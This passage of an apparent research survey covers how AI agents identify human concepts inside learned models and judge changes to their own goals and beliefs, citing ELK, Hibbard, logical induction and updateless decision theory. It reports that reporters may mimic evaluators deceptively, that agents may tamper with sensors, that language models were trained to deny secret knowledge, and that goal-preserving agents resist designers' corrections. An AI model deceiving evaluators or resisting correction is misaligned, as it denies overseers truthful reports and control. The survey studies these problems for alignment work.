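Yudkowsky points out that we can interpret the output of a program that predicts camera data, because it is supposed to match what the camera sends, but nothing similar fixes the meaning of the steps in between. One program might simulate every atom in the room. Another might simulate a different universe until a civilisation evolves there, then use its members' predictions of the data. To count diamonds using the second program, we would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts and look for a concept of diamond. We would also have to hope that they had worked out how many diamonds there are in our world.

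A third program might be a table that lists the camera data for every possible sequence of actions. If the agent chooses between two actions 100 times, the table needs about 10<sup>30</sup> rows. It predicts as well as the other programs, but no part of it stands for a diamond, so no rule could find diamonds in all three.

Even when the model contains the information, its format is arbitrary. Three bits of memory that read 101 could mean that there are five diamonds, or that the first and third of three shelves each hold one. The accuracy of the model's predictions doesn't determine which reading is right.

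Yudkowsky suggests a transparent prior, which restricts the agent to hypotheses in a language whose categories people can read. For example, every hypothesis could be a dynamic Bayesian network, which lists variables and how each depends on the others from one moment to the next. Such networks can imitate any computer with limited memory, so the restriction rules out very little. Because they represent causes, a goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The designers could also describe the structure of carbon and write a program to search the model for it. The program would look for objects made of three kinds of smaller part, six of each kind, with each object joined to four similar ones in a tetrahedron. It could run again whenever the agent's model changed.

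Searching for the cause of diamond pictures can identify the wrong object, since a photograph of a diamond held in front of the camera also causes them. Christiano raised the stranger possibility that a distant civilisation could run so many simulations of the agent that the civilisation became the most probable cause of everything the agent sees.

The main weakness of a transparent prior is that a readable model can simulate an unreadable one, as when AIXI-atomic explained quantum physics by a giant computer made of ordinary atoms. We can see when this would happen by comparing lengths. Let *L*<sub>r</sub> be the length in bits of the shortest readable description of a world, and *L*<sub>o</sub> the length of its shortest description in some opaque language. If an interpreter for the opaque language takes *c* bits to write in the readable one, then

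$$L_{\text{r}}\le L_{\text{o}}+c .$$

Suppose the best model with a category for diamonds takes 10,000 bits, the best opaque model takes 6,000, and the interpreter takes 1,000. The interpreter and the opaque model together take 7,000 bits, so a length-based prior like AIXI's favours them over the model with a category for diamonds by a factor of 2<sup>3,000</sup>. People could read every variable in the combined model, but those variables would be the memory cells of a computer. The proposal therefore needs a language rich enough that the shortest description of the world already has a category for diamonds.

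### A goal written as a specification

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, worked out a small case in which the search succeeds. The aim was to stop agents from taking control of their own sensors to satisfy their goals. Hibbard's agent first spends a training period learning a model *q* of its environment. It then switches to its real goal, which its designers wrote as a specification to match against parts of the model. The utility of a history *h* of actions and observations is

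$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where each *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent therefore averages over what might be happening out of sight.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world has three variables, each either on or off. The agent's two sensors show the first and third variables, unless the agent overrides them and makes them show something else. Its goal is to match the value of the variable that its sensors do not show. The world usually repeats a cycle of seven steps:

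| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variable (visible) | on | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Second variable (hidden) | off | on | off | on | on | on | off |
| Third variable (visible) | off | off | on | off | on | on | on |

The sensors show the same thing at steps 1 and 4, but different things follow, so the two visible variables cannot account for the cycle and there must be a third, hidden variable. If the agent overrides its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually continued in the meantime, so the memory of it must be in the world, not in the sensors. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct three-variable model, and that the specification will match the hidden variable.

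The agent then has a reason to leave its sensors alone. The hidden variable always has the value that the first variable had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. At each step, the first variable has a 1% chance of taking the opposite of its usual value. An agent that had overridden its sensors would miss these reversals and in the long run would be right only half the time. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in a world without chance, because an agent that has learned the laws of such a world no longer needs to look.

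The match depends on Hibbard's modelling language letting variables depend only on the present step or the one before. If the language allowed longer delays, the model would need only the first variable, which is normally on if exactly one of its values two and three steps earlier was on. The second sensor would repeat that variable's value from two steps earlier. This model would make the same predictions but have no hidden variable, so the specification would match nothing in it.

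Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this when they specify goals such as keeping a particular person healthy. The paper assumes that matching algorithms exist, but for a goal like that, matching would be most of the problem.

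### Caring about ghosts

Hibbard's agent aims to match a variable that exists. But Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the latent variables people value may correspond to nothing in the world. Someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, a machine trying to help this person has nothing to act on. Trees, by contrast, form a pattern that even an alien could recognise. Examining one tree gives information about others, which makes "tree" a candidate for a natural latent.

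Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person will give a low rank to a world with mass graves in the news, but will overlook a massacre that appears in none of the pictures. The machine might conclude that the person wants massacres kept out of the news. It could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions, but people often can't foresee an action's results. Someone who had never heard of genes could not judge a plan for genetic engineering.

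People's choices don't reveal all their values either. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people they will never meet. If nothing Wentworth does affects those people, a machine could watch every choice Wentworth makes without learning that Wentworth cares about them.

If the machine uses the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it. Wentworth wants a theory of when a latent variable corresponds to something outside the model, and to what. One reader doubted that a general rule could be enough, because how to handle a mismatch depends on the person's preferences. For instance, after learning that there are no ghosts, one person might care more about honouring the dead, while another might stop worrying.

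### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, treat finding a concept inside a learned model as a training problem. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes a video from the vault's camera and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The vault carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these plans may look good only because they put a fake diamond on the stand or tamper with the camera.

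To predict the video from a tampered camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. A direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, would do perfectly in this training. So would a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

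| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain sight | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The last row matters most, and it is the one the designers cannot include in the training set, because they would label it incorrectly. If they included it by mistake and labelled it "yes", training would favour the human simulator.

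To make the translation concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that people and the predictor both reason with networks of variables. A person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, then checks which value of the person's variable fits.

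In the worst case, the best predictor contains none of the variables people use. Christiano and colleagues think a machine is unlikely to model the world in terms of strings while people model it in terms of particles. They worry more about messy models that do not divide into anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so the designers need another way to select the translator. They could favour simple reporters, because the simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to define a few concepts. But the translator grows as more layers, such as molecules, atoms and fields, separate the predictor's variables from human concepts. The simulator stays the same size, so it becomes simpler than the translator when the predictor is large enough.

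Favouring fast reporters looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's calculations. It still fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little time. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen training set could prevent this.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on answers cannot guarantee an honest system. Suppose the evaluators are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method with no preference among systems that perform equally well may then produce one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators' mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will copy them. The proof assumes that people and the machine use the same variables,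 so the difficulty arises even when nothing needs translating. It doesn't cover methods that look inside the system or favour one kind for reasons other than performance.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it for the answers of an ideal evaluator. The training data would fit both a model that extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth and one that extrapolates to a more careful person's answers.

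### Extending a concept one case at a time

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Flint and co-authors responded to the report on the vault, doubting that any automatic method could safely extend a human concept from a limited set of easy cases. They required such a method to be safe, meaning that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". They also required it to generalise, meaning that the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

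Suppose a method always meets both requirements. The new "yes" is then certain to be correct, so the designers can add that case to the easy set and train again. The next reporter answers "yes" in at least one further case, which they can also add. As long as they can keep finding predictors that compute the necessary information, they can repeat this until every case is settled, so a method that could safely extend a concept a little could extend it to every case.

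Flint and co-authors find this implausible, because some cases depend on what people value. Suppose someone wants to know whether their dog will be healthy after robotic surgery, and one possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog's molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth, so it would starve. An owner who knew nothing about molecular handedness would find nothing wrong with the dog's body, even after it died.

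A method could learn from ordinary examples that moving or turning a dog does not affect its health. But it would have to treat mirroring differently from moving and turning for dogs, and not for diamonds, since nobody minds if a diamond is mirrored. Flint and co-authors argue that making this distinction requires knowing what people want from dogs and diamonds, while the training set contains only answers to factual questions. A method would need information about values either to identify when to stop extending a concept or to extend it without ever having to stop.

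The dog is an imperfect example, because a good predictor could foresee that it would starve. The designers would learn this if they thought to ask whether the dog could eat. But they may ask only whether it is healthy, and then the answer depends on what "healthy" covers.

Several readers objected that repetition cannot create evidence. If a Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that the training answers support, adding those conclusions to the training set gives it no new information. Flint and co-authors agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't settle how much information the original answers contain. The repetition might just be a slow way of working out their consequences.

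The assumption of perfect safety is more doubtful. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is about 37%. Flint and co-authors suggested combining reporters trained on different kinds of sensor data and accepting a "yes" only when they agree. A reader replied that this may not help if the reporters make the same mistakes.

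Other readers thought a reporter could leave ambiguous cases unresolved. If a plan takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it, nobody has to decide whether it is still the same diamond, because the vault can choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone. One reader added that Flint and co-authors had limited their argument to questions with objective answers, so they could not object that the method would have to settle questions of value.

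But the reporter can leave a case unresolved only if it can detect that the case is ambiguous. Suppose that every pilot at a paragliding event has been either both licensed and experienced or neither, and then an experienced pilot arrives from abroad without the right licence. A reporter could detect that this pilot has only one of two features that had always occurred together, and decline to answer. It would also have to ignore harmless novelties, such as an unfamiliar name. The reply works well for the diamond, since the vault can usually find a plan with a familiar outcome. It works less well for the dog, because a reporter that has no concept of molecular handedness may treat mirroring as no more unusual than turning the dog around.

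Endless improvement also may not lead to a complete answer. Suppose that a classifier can tell whether an essay is about astrology if the essay has fewer than 100,000 characters. If a longer essay ends in a space, the classifier can safely delete the space and try again. Each round extends the classifier to essays with one more space at the end. Even after infinitely many rounds, it cannot handle a long book.

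Flint and co-authors accepted this point and suggested requiring each round to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases. If the share were half, fewer than one case in a thousand would remain after ten rounds. But this is a much stronger requirement than settling one new case, so proving that no method can meet it would rule out less. They did not formally prove impossibility or show that their original process converges.

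### Looking for truth in language models

Researchers have studied parts of the problem in language models, usually by testing whether a model represents a statement as true. Their main tool is a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the network's internal activity. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), earlier work on "quirky" language models showed that probes could recover correct answers even when the models answered incorrectly.

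Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to act on a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Another language model then tried to guess the secret. Evidence from the trained model's internal activity consistently improved the guesses, but the best methods used only the trained model's inputs and outputs. The guessing model was also told what kind of secret to look for, which makes this task easier than finding an unfamiliar concept.

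A harder test is to find truth without correct answers for the task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this with two sizes of the language model Llama 3.1. Some of their methods used no correct answers, including one that searched for a feature that changes sign between a statement and its negation. A different method trained a probe on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and applied it to harder ones.

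The smaller model received pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. On statements from a fact-checking website, every method except one kind of ensemble gave answers that matched political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

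Truth changes sign between a statement and its negation, but so does agreement with a particular character or party. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever such feature is most prominent in the model. A method can also miss the wanted concept when it is not prominent enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that used no labels did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered.

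Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. No other method scored above 0.75. A concept learned from easy cases can therefore generalize far beyond them on one model but less well on another.

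Another of their tests is relevant to whether a reporter could leave ambiguous cases open. They mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and checked whether the methods were less confident about the opinions. A perfect method would be confident only about the mathematics, so the mathematics would account for all the variation in its scores. For every method that did not use correct answers for the task, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation, where 50% would mean no difference between the two. Some of these methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they detected something like truth but not the limits of where it applies.

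*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for truth do not transfer reliably between markedly different tasks, and concludes that language models probably represent truth in several incompatible ways. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that transfer depends on the model. A probe for correct answers in a Llama model beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was built from, and by 15.2 points on others. Probes in a Gemma model did worse on average than always guessing the more common label when applied to other datasets.

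Moving a probe between models is closer to the situation of an agent trying to find an old concept after changing its model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a probe fitted to the original Mistral-7B still worked on a version trained further to follow instructions. It classified 95.8% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 95.9% for a probe fitted to the new version. On statements about translations from Spanish, the old probe did better, with 88.8% correct compared with 84.1%.

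*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes between separately trained models. A probe that predicted from a partial solution whether one model would solve a mathematics problem also worked on other models. It scored 78.0 on the 100-point version of the ranking score, 3.8 points below probes trained and tested on the same model. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is a good reason to expect them to share categories with one another and with us. We have less reason to expect that of a predictor that learned only from the vault's sensors.

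## How a reflective agent judges changes to its own concepts and goals

The vault's designers have to connect their goal to the predictor's model from outside. A reflective agent is one that can represent and evaluate its own beliefs, concepts and goals. It could make that connection itself, and it could also refuse to adopt the new model. It needs a standard for deciding, and the obvious candidates are its current goals and beliefs.

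### Judging the future by the present goal

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the argument precise and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate their future in a particular way. Like AIXI, their agent takes an action and receives a percept in each cycle, but it also chooses the utility function or policy (the rule for selecting actions) that it will use in the next cycle.

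In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from the rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the choice, suppose that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per cycle if it tries to win and 0.1 if it doesn't care, and that each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The value of each option depends on how the agent evaluates its future:

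| Type of agent | Function it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects from its future self | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever it will have then | The same as now | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The same as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Whatever the new function leads to | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its function alone, because it foresees that its future self would play badly. It values an action *a* after a history *h* by

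$$Q_t(ha)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u_t(hae)+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi'}(hae)\big],$$

where *e* is the next percept, γ is the discount (0.9 in the example) and π′ is the policy that the agent will follow after *a*. *V<sub>t</sub>* is the value of everything that follows, which the agent still measures with its present function *u<sub>t</sub>*.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The stronger theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster.

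The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and that neither its utilities nor its predictions depend on the modifications themselves. The second assumption is a large one for an agent like Emmy, whose neighbours may be able to inspect her. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

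Designers may also not want an agent to preserve its goals. If they made a mistake in the original function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### When the present goal does not cover the new states

The theorem does not cover ontology change. Its utility functions assign a number to every finite history of actions and percepts, and the sets of possible actions and percepts never change. The agent can therefore apply *u<sub>t</sub>* no matter what it comes to believe about physics.

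A diamond-maker that adopts nuclear physics has no utilities to put into the formula until it has interpreted its goal in terms of that physics, so it can't yet compare keeping the goal with changing it. Yudkowsky calls the problem of interpreting the goal utility rebinding.

After the agent has chosen an interpretation, the argument for preservation applies again, but it would have applied equally to a different choice. Suppose that the agent's successor will face the earlier choice between 100 ordinary carbon atoms and 105 atoms from the stock that is 10% carbon-14. It will take the 105 if it counts both isotopes equally, and the 100 if it counts only carbon-12. In the first case every atom is worth 10. In the second, each carbon-12 atom is worth 10.101, so the 99 in the ordinary batch are worth 1,000 and the 94.5 in the other about 955. The agent would assess the two successors like this:

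| Interpretation the agent has adopted | Successor that counts both | Successor that counts only carbon-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both isotopes count equally | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Only carbon-12 counts | 955 | 1,000 |

An agent that adopts either interpretation prefers a successor that shares it. The old function assigned 10 to every carbon atom, which is consistent with both rows, so wanting to preserve the old goal doesn't favor either interpretation.

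The old function provides a partial test when the agent can predict a change's effects using its current concepts. If it predicts that studying physics would make it stop producing anything it now calls diamond, it has a reason to avoid studying physics or to protect its goal first. The test rules out interpretations that abandon the clear cases. But an agent with no concept of isotopes can't ask whether it would approve of a successor that ignores carbon-14.

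### Trusting later beliefs

An agent that judges new beliefs by its present ones seems to face a similar obstacle. Demski's essay on decision theory, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), discusses an argument based on work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. According to the argument, if an agent rates possible beliefs by how well they would guide its decisions, it will rate its current beliefs highest. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. For example, if Bob has more information than Alice, she can expect his beliefs to be more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. She can trust her own later beliefs for the same reason.

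An agent that acts only on proofs can't easily have this kind of trust. Suppose its later self will use the same rules, and the agent wants to prove that anything its later self proves will be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this about every *P* could therefore prove anything, including that 1 + 1 = 3. So a consistent agent can't prove that its own methods are reliable in general. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, extends to successors with more powerful methods. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

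In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues constructed a probabilistic reasoner that does come to trust its later beliefs. It assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, including sentences about its own probabilities. We can think of these probabilities as prices at which the reasoner has to buy and sell shares in the sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

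A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day. If the reasoner always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that, so its total gain grows without limit.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the reasoner in this way. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible net worths, taken over every day and every assignment of truth values logically compatible with the theorems proved by that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

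A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "*A* or *B*" is a theorem but neither *A* nor *B* is provable, and that shares in *A* and *B* cost 20 and 30 cents. The trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1.

The criterion also requires the reasoner's price for each sentence to converge. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The same strategy would make unlimited money from the agent that kept swinging between two false hypotheses about a fair coin. More generally, if an efficient method can find a pattern among logical truths, the reasoner has to learn that pattern, or a trader could profit from it.

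Garrabrant and colleagues compute suitable prices by simulating a growing collection of traders with limited budgets. Each day they look for prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 80 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 80 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would be stable. Because orders must instead change gradually, there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells, and over a series of such sentences the price approaches 80 cents.

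The theorems on self-trust include

$$P_n(\phi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big],$$

where φ<sub>*n*</sub> is the *n*th sentence in an efficiently computable series and *f*(*n*) is a later day. The two sides get arbitrarily close as *n* grows, so the reasoner's present probability for a sentence matches the probability it expects to have later. If it expected the price to rise, a trader could buy now and sell later. Another theorem shows roughly that, on the supposition that it will later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, the reasoner already gives the sentence a probability of at least 95%. It can still disagree with its later self about paradoxical sentences.

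Unlike a proof-based agent, the reasoner can therefore have good grounds to accept beliefs that it hasn't worked out yet. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, the known bounds on how long that takes are weak, and the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. The guarantees also assume a fixed language. The reasoner has prices for only finitely many sentences at a time and considers new questions as it adds more, but the language itself doesn't change. A language as rich as that of arithmetic can describe simulations of atoms or of quantum fields, but the theorems don't identify which of these descriptions contain diamonds.

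### Changing beliefs without conditioning

A logical inductor can revise its probabilities just by computing for longer, without a new observation to condition on. In a talk on the lessons of logical induction, Demski connected this with radical probabilism, a view of rational belief that Richard Jeffrey had developed much earlier.

Jeffrey's starting point was ordinary perception. A jeweller glances at a stone in dim light, and her credence that it is a diamond rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She may be unable to state any proposition that she has become certain of, so conditionalization has no input. Jeffrey's rule starts from the new credence in *D*, that the stone is a diamond, and calculates her credence in any other proposition *A*:

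$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=P_{\text{new}}(D)\,P_{\text{old}}(A\mid D)+P_{\text{new}}(\text{not }D)\,P_{\text{old}}(A\mid\text{not }D).$$

If the chance that the stone will sell for over $1,000 is 0.8 if it is a diamond and 0.1 if it isn't, her credence that it will sell for that much rises from 0.45 to 0.73. We can describe the same change as virtual evidence. She updates as if she had received a signal nine times as likely from a diamond as from anything else, but she doesn't have to say what the signal was.

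Jeffrey's rule is still rigid, meaning that credences conditional on *D* stay the same. Radical probabilism permits updates by this rule but does not require them. An agent may also change its conditional credences, or change its mind without a new observation.

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) develops a rule for some of these changes. It applies when we learn that a proposition is true and, in doing so, change our view of what makes it true. For instance, a chemist might become sure that a sample is carbon and also raise the probability that it is carbon-14, given that it is carbon, from 0.01 to 0.1. A rigid rule would keep that conditional probability at 0.01.

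Demski's talk describes an agent that suspects all its hypotheses are bad. Conditioning handles this suspicion poorly, because "I don't have a good hypothesis" makes no predictions, so evidence can't confirm it in the usual way. Under radical probabilism, the agent can lower its confidence in all its hypotheses without first finding a better one.

This removes the objection that an agent changing its ontology is irrational if it changes its beliefs other than by conditioning, but it gives little guidance on how those beliefs should change. The filmgoer who thought about language levels and raised the probability of a thriller from 0.5 to 0.62 did nothing wrong, but an unexplained fall to 0.1 would also be consistent with the laws of probability. Reverse Bayesianism would forbid both changes. Self-trust is an intermediate constraint, under which an agent shouldn't expect its credence to move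 in a particular direction. But the agent can apply it only to propositions it already understands, and the filmgoer had no expectation about how thinking of language levels would affect the probability of a thriller.

### What an earlier self would have chosen

Instead of evaluating each change when it comes, an agent could follow a policy fixed in advance. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. If *p* is the agent's prior, *u* its utility and π a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation, one version chooses

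$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[u\mid\text{I follow }\pi\big].$$

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying now only loses it $10. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, so an agent following UDT pays.

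An updateless agent should have no need to bind its future self, because that self will act on the same commitments anyway. Demski and colleagues prove a version of this. If the utility of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it produces, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They consider the result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust decisions it can't predict. They also prove a theorem for an agent that makes one decision at a time, assuming the agent knows how good its best future choice will be, but not necessarily what that choice is.

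Like the theorem about realistic agents, these results take the list of situations as given. A diamond-maker in 1900 could not have chosen a policy for carbon-14. Its prior covered no world with isotopes, so it would have had no preference about what to do in one.

A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a bad basis for lifelong commitments. An updateless version would also need to plan for each set of beliefs it might later hold, but a sentence fully describing one such set would be far larger than any it can yet assign a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these large sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions will make a version of updateless decision theory possible.

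### Revising the prior after a discovery

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) discuss agents that were unaware of something when they made their commitments and later discover it. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, which may be impossible if it has learned that the planned action is not allowed. An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at the start, given what it is now aware of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior, without conditioning the prior on what it has observed.

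They illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two players each either swerve or dare to drive on, and crash if both dare. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. A normal opponent swerves if she would dare whatever happens, and dares if she would respond by swerving. Alice later realises that the opponent could be what Macé and colleagues call "crazy", a type that always dares. Her payoffs are:

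| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Opponent who always dares |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 |

At first Alice knows only about the normal type of opponent, so she commits to daring. Then her opponent dares, and she thinks of the other type. If she decides that its prior probability should have been 0.2, always daring would have been worth −2 on average, so she swerves. If she decides on 0.05, always daring would have been worth −0.5, since a normal opponent would have predicted her policy and swerved. She therefore keeps her commitment and crashes. An agent that updated in the usual way would swerve in both cases.

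A normal opponent can exploit Alice's openness if it knows that she will settle on 0.2. It can dare just to make her think of the other type, and she will swerve and get −1 instead of 0. A closed-minded Alice would have made the opponent swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer the revised prior, because refusing to revise would protect Alice from one opponent but lose her too much against the other.

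In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that an agent should expect any future update to match its prior, so it need not plan for future updates. An author replied that open-minded agents need not violate this principle, but that the principle doesn't settle what Alice should do once she has thought of the specific possibility. That reply seems right, since an agent can't have expectations about a possibility it hasn't thought of.

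Demski's broader argument for open-mindedness is that ordinary UDT has trouble learning even when its prior leaves nothing out. Suppose the prior gave a 50% chance to being born in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update normally on Earth. UDT would then refuse Omega's offer on Earth forever, however clear it became that there were no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities like this.

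A defender of UDT could reply that the agent departs from the locally best action only when its prior gives it a good reason, and that an agent which ignores such reasons will want to modify itself to stop ignoring them. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose people build an updateless AI but can't tell which of two priors represents their own beliefs. They would want the AI to find out which one does, rather than compromise between the two forever. Real people are in this position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse. A reviewer of the essay agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and proposed being updateless about physics while learning about logic.

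Macé and colleagues don't specify how to choose the revised prior. They also leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values, and refer readers to discussions of ontological crises. For the diamond-maker, the question about values is the harder one, because even with a prior that covers isotopes, it can't calculate which policy it should have chosen until it has decided how much to value carbon-14.

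They suggest an open-minded agent might make itself closed-minded if it thought staying open could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now. A diamond-maker in 1900 might have done this to avoid losing its interest in diamonds. Its policy would then have had no provision for isotopes when it encountered carbon-14.

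## Universal agents that model themselves as part of the world

A diamond-maker in 1900 would have had a policy for isotopes if its prior had covered every world it might live in. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but not AIXI's own world, because AIXI is not computable. Several theories try to address this by giving AIXI-like agents hypotheses about themselves.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

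The basic obstacle comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting bits, there is a computable program that runs the method and outputs whichever bit the method assigns the lower probability. The method therefore never gives the program's next bit a probability above 1/2. This means that a predictor that learns every computable sequence, as AIXI's does, can't be computable. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a generalisation of the argument to reject the claim that Solomonoff's prior is truly universal.

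A more powerful computer doesn't help. Suppose AIXI could consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no program can answer. Its hypotheses would then have to include programs that consult the same oracle. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for this larger class of hypotheses would need an even stronger oracle. This holds for every oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

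AIXI faces a further difficulty because it has to choose actions. A program can approach the predictor's probabilities from below, by listing ever higher lower bounds on each of them. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities can be approached in this way, and the mixture of them all is also such an environment. But to choose an action, AIXI has to compare expected rewards, and lower bounds alone never show which of two numbers is larger. AIXI's behaviour is therefore not among its hypotheses, although its predictions are. If its world contains another AIXI, realizability fails, and AIXI is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict that world.

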